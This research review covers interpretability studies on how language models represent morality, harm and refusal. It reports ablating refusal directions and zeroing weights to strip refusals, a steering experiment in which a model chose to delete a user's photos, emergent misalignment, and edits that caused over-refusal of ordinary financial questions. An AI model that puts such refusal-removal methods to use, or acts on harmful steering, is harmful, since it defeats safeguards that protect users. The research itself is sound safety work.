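For the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers estimated which direction at a given layer makes the model more likely to produce moral words such as "ethics" later on. They then removed this category direction or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of these models, either change weakened the preference between the two versions of a moral pair by 2 to 11%. Preferences on other pairs weakened less or not at all. The category direction is more specific to morality than the stance direction, but moral verdicts barely depend on it.

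### What "erasing morality" could mean

The choice of labels determines which of these directions an eraser removes. With the labels "good deed" and "bad deed", it removes something like the stance direction, and with "moral matter" and "other matter", something like the category direction. Reblitz-Richardson's foundation directions are closer to the category direction, because they come from comparing moral text with neutral text.

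Erasing the category direction would leave nearly all of a model's ability to judge conduct intact, so a researcher couldn't conclude from unchanged behavior that the model doesn't need morality to behave well. Erasing the stance direction might make a model behave worse because it would also become less able to judge what is risky or rude. To tell these effects apart, researchers could ask the edited model to judge manners, prudence and taste as well as morality. If all of these judgments got worse, the edit removed more than morality.

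Better labels would also help. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of "twins", in which the action stays the same but different people bear the consequences. For example, one twin describes driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the other without fastening your own. People see the first mainly as a moral matter and the second as a matter of prudence. A linear classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, so the distinction is present in the hidden states. An eraser fitted to many such twins would be less likely to remove a topic or general disapproval by mistake, although it would still target only the category "moral".

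### From judgments to choices

Cho and colleagues measured ratings, Reblitz-Richardson measured continuations, and Liga and colleagues mostly measured the probabilities of approving and disapproving words. None of these measurements shows whether a model acts less ethically after an edit. A model can correctly judge an act to be wrong and still choose it, as OLMo-3 did in *Principled Under Pressure*.

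Liga and colleagues came closest to testing moral choice when they presented the two versions of a pair as options A and B and had the model complete "I choose Option". Unedited models chose the better option for about 90% of pairs. Removing the output of the ten attention heads that most affected moral answers weakened this preference by a median of 24% on moral pairs, but the effect was larger than that of every random set of ten heads in only six of the 14 models. Removing the same heads affected verdicts in words more consistently, so some models may use a partly different mechanism to choose between options. The experiment also removed heads rather than a direction, and it tested only which phrase a model picks from a list, which is very different from doing what the phrase describes.

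### Adding and removing a "pain" direction

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tested more harmful choices using a direction they associate with pain. They found it in 25 open models by comparing sentences about physical, emotional and other kinds of pain with sentences about fear, anger, ordinary bodily sensations and neutral events. They then removed the main directions along which the comparison sentences varied. The direction responded more when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when users described their own suffering. The paper leaves open whether models can feel anything.

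The researchers fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 32B for the task and asked it to press one of two buttons. Adding this direction greatly changed its choices. The table shows how often it chose to delete the user's poems and photos of their children, depending on the alternative and on which direction the researchers added.

| Alternative button | None added | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
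| Does nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Turns on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Deletes the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

The model still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so general damage is unlikely to explain these choices. It's also doubtful that the model had come to prefer harm, because on 52% of prompts it named the harmful button both when asked which would be better to press and when asked which would be worse. Steering seems to have pushed it toward the harmful option regardless of the question. The effect also held only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

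Tagliabue and colleagues tested removing the pain direction in a separate experiment. In the main version, they projected it out of every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state, so no layer could write along it. They also removed a subspace of several pain directions, in the style of LEACE. For comparison, they removed directions for fear and negative emotion, a random direction and, for the subspace test, a random subspace of the same size.

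The researchers then gave the models 100 conversations in which users insulted them, rejected their work or accused them of wrongdoing. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before the edit. The exception was the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, which began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. When a user told it that it had no thoughts or feelings, it replied "That's a good one!" It treated the hostility as a joke in 26 of its 100 replies after the researchers removed two versions of the pain direction, but in none before the edit or after any of the comparison edits.

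The other models didn't change, but this is weak evidence that the direction is unimportant. Most of them already agreed with the hostile user or answered that an AI has no feelings, so there was no visible distress to remove. The ablation experiment also didn't include the buttons, so it didn't test whether removing the direction would make a model more willing to delete someone's photos.

One should not expect removing a moral direction to have the opposite effect of adding it. In the steering tests on neutral prompts, the vector added at standard strength was about 0.6 times as long as the hidden state. Removal takes away only the component already present, which may be small. The button results show that adding a large vector along this direction can make a model choose harm, but they don't show that the model normally uses the direction to avoid harm.

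### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Moral directions may also affect how bad behaviour spreads. In an effect called emergent misalignment, models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begin to misbehave in other ways, such as giving malicious advice. Cho and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that this happens because different kinds of "bad" already lie close together in the model's hidden states.

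If they are right, projecting a shared direction out of the hidden states during fine-tuning might limit the spread. The model would have to learn the narrow task without using that direction, and so might not learn to behave badly in general. Unlike ordinary erasure, the projection would stop when training ends, so the finished model could use the direction again. Better behaviour would then show that the model had learned something narrower, but not how it acts when it cannot represent the concept.

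## Does avoiding harm depend on the model's representation of harm?

Researchers can weaken a chat model's refusals while leaving its recognition of harm largely intact. This doesn't show whether the model needs that recognition to refuse. To test that, researchers can remove the model's recognition of harm, or its moral judgment, and see whether it still refuses.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

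The reverse test makes sense only if a model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this by comparing hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that chat software adds after the request. Hidden states at the first of these tokens cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the second cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. A harmful request that the model accepts therefore tends to lie near other harmful requests at the first token and near harmless ones at the second.

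The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the directions' effects, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Models tended to answer "Certainly" even about harmless requests when the harmfulness direction was added, but mostly answered "No" when the refusal direction was added.

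The second result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request and also a typical refusal word. In comments on their blog post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers said that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. If so, it would produce "No" whether or not the model's judgment had changed. The "Certainly" answers are better evidence, since a general push toward refusing would not produce them. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated that part, adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's replies. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that compared it with a random direction of the same size.

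Adding the harmfulness direction made models refuse, so recognizing harm can evidently trigger refusal. But steering can't show whether refusal requires recognizing harm.

### Evidence that refusal depends on harm features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to testing this by suppressing features related to harm inside Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the learned features that most affected refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. They used the term "refusal features" for those that appeared in all seven categories, and "harm features" for the rest, which seemed to represent particular harms such as violence or drugs.

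Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The models also became less likely to begin a reply with "I", the usual first word of their refusals. So a good part of the refusal signal seems to depend on the harm features. In a separate test, the researchers suppressed the harm features but held the refusal features at their original values. This had little effect on refusal in Llama, which suggests that its harm features affect refusal mainly through the refusal features.

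The edit, though, pushed the harm features well below zero instead of setting them to zero, so it was closer to reversing a direction than erasing it. The researchers also drew all the features from a pool chosen for similarity to the refusal direction, so some of the "harm" features may represent refusal.

### Harm can be readable before a harmful answer

A model that recognizes harm may not avoid it. Zhao and colleagues examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal harmfulness signal was largely unchanged. They also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by which cluster its hidden state falls into. On harmful requests disguised by persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time using hidden states from Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect harm.

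*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states can also register harm only later, while the model is writing a harmful answer, and not when it processes the request. It also found separate directions for harm and refusal in five model families. The harm direction for answers comes from comparing harmful answers with benign ones, so it may partly reflect topic and vocabulary, as toxicity directions do.

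Li and Harris (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SafeDepth* with models that skip some layers to save computation. Harmful intent was already detectable in earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could still determine whether the final answer was safe.

Developers may be able to link a model's representation of harm more closely to refusal. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful requests and answers activated the harm and refusal directions at the same time. The average success rate of attacks fell to about a fifth of its original level in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The training also included examples of refusals, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the link between harm and refusal. Still, if the link needed strengthening, the original models were probably not making full use of their ability to detect harm.

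### What happens to moral judgment when refusal goes

Reblitz-Richardson removed a refusal direction from three chat models and tested their moral judgment on 48 forced-choice scenarios. The results differed by model.

OLMo-3 stopped refusing after the edit, and its accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one scenario. In a second run with other harmful requests, its accuracy was 0.79, two more correct answers than before the edit. Qwen2.5 7B also stopped refusing, and its accuracy fell from 0.875 to 0.812, which was within the range for random edits.

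In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the refusal rate fell only from 90% to 47.5%, but judgment accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604, a loss of seven scenarios. Random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747. With the edit at half strength, Llama already judged four fewer scenarios correctly while its refusal rate was still 90%, so its worse judgment was not a by-product of refusing less. The direction itself seems to carry something that Llama uses to judge.

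Probes that separate moral text from neutral text stayed at 100% accuracy in all three models, including Llama. But a model can represent that a scenario is about theft and still give the wrong verdict, so the study would have missed the damage to Llama if it had relied on probes alone.

The geometry would have been misleading too. In Llama, the direction for the decision to refuse and the direction for moral verdicts had a cosine of only 0.08, even lower than the 0.10 in OLMo-3. Nearly perpendicular directions looked like evidence of independence, yet removing refusal from Llama harmed its judgment. (The cosines come from the last token before the reply and the ablation used a different layer, so the two measurements don't strictly contradict each other.)

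Even without any edit, OLMo-3 complied with borderline requests at similar rates whether or not it comprehended their moral content (77% when it did and 73% when it didn't).

### What refusal responds to

To find out which information refusal uses, Reblitz-Richardson ran a patching test, which copies internal states from one prompt to another. It used pairs of closely matched requests. In one pair, the user wants help planning how to embezzle an employer's funds, or how to handle them honestly and keep clean records. The test works like this:

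1. Run both requests through the model.
2. Copy the information that differs from one run into the other, where it feeds into the last token before the reply. Measure how far this moves that token's hidden state along the refusal direction and along the judgment direction.
3. Repeat the copying, but restrict it to a chosen set of directions, such as the main moral ones. Divide the new movement by the movement in step 2.

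A result of 1 would mean that the chosen directions carry everything that matters for the decision, and 0 that they carry nothing that does. The table shows the results for OLMo-3 as the set of moral directions grows. The refusal figures pool 42 pairs.

| Directions copied | Share of effect on judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 moral directions | 0.46 | 0.27 |
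| 8 moral directions | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 moral directions | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Harm direction alone | – | 0.33 |

As the moral subspace grew, it accounted for more and more of what influenced judgment, but its share of what influenced refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Even the largest version of the subspace left out 76% of what influenced refusal (95% interval 59% to 87%).

Most of the moral subspace's effect on refusal came from harm. In the original 23 pairs, copying the harm direction alone changed refusal nearly as much as copying the three-dimensional moral subspace (0.026 and 0.028 on the study's scale). With harm removed, copying the rest of the subspace changed refusal by 0.013, near the limit of what the test could detect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm and depends little on the broader moral information involved in judgment.

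That conclusion is reasonable as a comparison between harm and the rest of morality, but the harm direction accounts for only a third of the full effect on refusal. The other two-thirds could come from other information about harm, from topic, or from particular words, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. The gap between judgment and refusal is also uncertain, because the only confidence interval computed for it includes zero. By the study's estimate, it would take about 140 pairs to resolve this. The test also measures movement inside the model, not actual refusals. In a related test of harmful intent, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests.

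Reblitz-Richardson ran the patching at layer 12 in both Llama and OLMo-3. In Llama, the moral subspace carried 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 in OLMo-3. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw broadly on moral information, which would explain why removing its refusal direction damaged its judgment. Qwen fell in between, but 19 pairs were too few to classify it.

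If these results are right, erasing broad moral information should weaken refusal much more in Llama than in OLMo-3. The effect would also depend heavily on the layer. In Llama, replacing harmful content with harmless content reduced the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, where refusal already seems to be determined. Erasing harm only at layer 16 might therefore leave Llama's refusals unchanged, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that they don't depend on recognizing harm.

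Reblitz-Richardson gave a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, seven benign requests and began its reasoning with an argument that answering would assist a harmful act. The model refused all seven. This small test suggests that a written judgment can control refusal. But the paper's example of such an argument also said that the safe action was to decline, so the model may just have followed that instruction.

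### Removing the judgment direction

In the closest linear test of the reverse question, Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3's hidden states just before it approved of something with those just before it disapproved, within sets of scenarios that had the same correct answer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for the model's verdict. Reblitz-Richardson projected this direction out at one layer, for every token, while the model generated replies to 100 harmful requests, and also tested the model's judgment on 120 forced-choice items.

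| Direction removed | Refusal rate | Judgment accuracy | Changed to refusing | Changed to complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.742 | – | – |
| Judgment | 74% | 0.758 | 12 | 0 |
| Refusal | 78% | 0.750 | 33 | 17 |
| Assistant's voice | 63% | 0.725 | 1 | 0 |
| Five random directions | 62% each | 0.733 to 0.750 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the judgment direction made the model refuse more, by 12 points compared with removing random directions (95% interval, 6 to 19). If moral disapproval simply drove refusal, we would expect the model to refuse less.

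But the model could still make moral judgments. It got two more items right than before, so whatever it needs for judging was still available, in other directions or in later layers that could recompute it. The experiment therefore shows how removing one direction associated with verdicts affects refusal, but not how a model that can't tell right from wrong would behave.

The increase has other possible explanations. If the hidden states normally lean toward approval, setting that component to zero would shift all of them toward disapproval, which would be consistent with all 12 changes going the same way. The random directions are also a weak control, because removing one usually changes a hidden state very little. The direction for the assistant's voice is a better comparison, and removing it changed the outcome for one request.

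Reblitz-Richardson is cautious about the result too. Judgment may feed into the refusal decision, or the edit may just have removed another direction close to the one that controls refusal. Checking whether the 12 requests were already borderline would help decide between these explanations, but that analysis has not been run. The 12-point increase is also smaller than the 14 points the experiment was designed to detect reliably.

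The strangest result in the table is that removing the refusal direction in this way raised the refusal rate to 78%. It also reversed half of all decisions, some each way. The replies were coherent, so the model was not simply broken. Evidently, projecting out a direction at a single layer doesn't reliably remove the behaviour the direction is named for. The same could be true of judgment, which is one reason Reblitz-Richardson treats the patching results as the main causal evidence.

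### Removing weights instead of directions

In April 2026, Orgad and colleagues removed a wider set of abilities by setting individual weights to zero. This method is not linear erasure and doesn't guarantee anything about what probes can detect. For each ability, they chose weights that supported it and spared those important for ordinary tasks.

In their main experiment, the researchers removed the models' ability to write harmful answers by altering at most about 0.001% of the weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0 in Qwen2.5 14B, even when the researchers tried to get around refusal. The models largely kept their ability to recognize harmful requests. Qwen still identified 90% of them, down from 99%. Llama identified all of them but also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Scores for explaining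 why a request was harmful, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen.

The edit also affected harmless subjects close to the ones that models learn to refuse. Llama refused 70% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2% before the edit. Qwen usually answered them, but began with an apology 73% of the time.

In the same study's reverse test, the researchers removed weights that supported harm detection in Qwen2.5 14B. The model then answered that 99% of harmful requests were not harmful. It still refused 81% of harmful requests, down from 100%, and its answers did not become more harmful when the researchers tried to get around refusal. Taken at face value, the model kept most of its avoidance of harm after it stopped recognizing requests as harmful.

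The edited model also called every harmless request harmless, so it may only have lost the ability to answer "yes". Its average score on general benchmarks fell from 0.66 to 0.51, and at least one of those benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. It could still explain the harm in a request almost as well as before (4.5 out of 5), although in that test it was told that the request was harmful and only had to explain why. The researchers did not report probes on the edited model's hidden states, which could have shown whether it still represented harm.

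In Llama, the attempt to remove only harm detection failed because removing more weights also reduced factual recall and fluency. Llama seems to use much of the same machinery to detect harm and to do other things.

Another removal experiment suggests that avoiding harm depends partly on understanding it. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that helped Qwen explain why requests are harmful, the model still identified 99% of harmful requests and refused 98% of them when asked directly. But when the researchers tried to get around refusal, the harmfulness of its answers rose from 0.17 to 0.51. Knowing why a request is harmful may matter most when refusal is bypassed. Alternatively, the removed weights may have supported refusal as well as explanation, which is how Orgad and colleagues interpret the result.

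Removing refusal weights from Qwen also had more side effects than removing a refusal direction from OLMo-3. Qwen then identified only 63% of harmful requests. After a more drastic edit, it identified 18%, and its explanations were fluent but wrong. One explanation was that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

### Which abilities changed in each study

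The table lists these removals and the attention-head experiment by Liga, Yu and Magnini, who measured judgment but not refusal. A dash means the study did not report a comparable measurement. Recognition percentages are the share of harmful requests that the model identified, except where the table mentions probes. Production is how harmful the answers were when researchers tried to get around refusal.

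| Study and model | Removed | Recognition | Moral judgment | Production | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-3 7B | Refusal direction | Moral probes stay at 100% | 0.75 → 0.73 | – | 25% → 0% |
| Reblitz-Richardson, Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal direction | Moral probes stay at 100% | 0.875 → 0.812 | – | 100% → 0% |
| Reblitz-Richardson, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal direction | Moral probes stay at 100% | 0.75 → 0.604 | – | 90% → 47.5% |
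| Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-3 7B | Judgment direction, one layer | – | 0.742 → 0.758 | – | 62% → 74% |
| Orgad and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Weights for harmful answers | 99% → 100%, with more false alarms | – | 0.55 → 0.04 | 85% → 99% |
| Orgad and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | Weights for harmful answers | 99% → 90% | – | 0.17 → 0 | 100% → 100% |
| Orgad and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | Weights for detection | 99% → 0% | – | 0.17 → 0.07 | 100% → 81% |
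| Orgad and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | Weights for explanation | 99% → 99% | – | 0.17 → 0.51 | 100% → 98% |
| Yeo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Harm features (suppressed) | – | – | – | Internal signal halved; refusal less likely |
| Liga and colleagues, 14 models | Ten attention heads | – | Gap between acceptable and unacceptable acts shrinks by 37–39% | – | – |

No study in the table measured both moral judgment and harmful output. The edit by Liga and colleagues weakened moral judgment, so measuring refusal in the same edited models would be an easy next step, though the attention heads it changed also contribute to judgments about manners and prudence.

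Two rows bear most directly on the reverse question, but neither settles it. Removing the judgment direction left judgment intact, so the experiment could not show whether refusal survives the loss of judgment. Removing the detection weights completely changed the model's answers about harm, but without a probe it is unclear whether the model stopped representing harm or only stopped reporting it.
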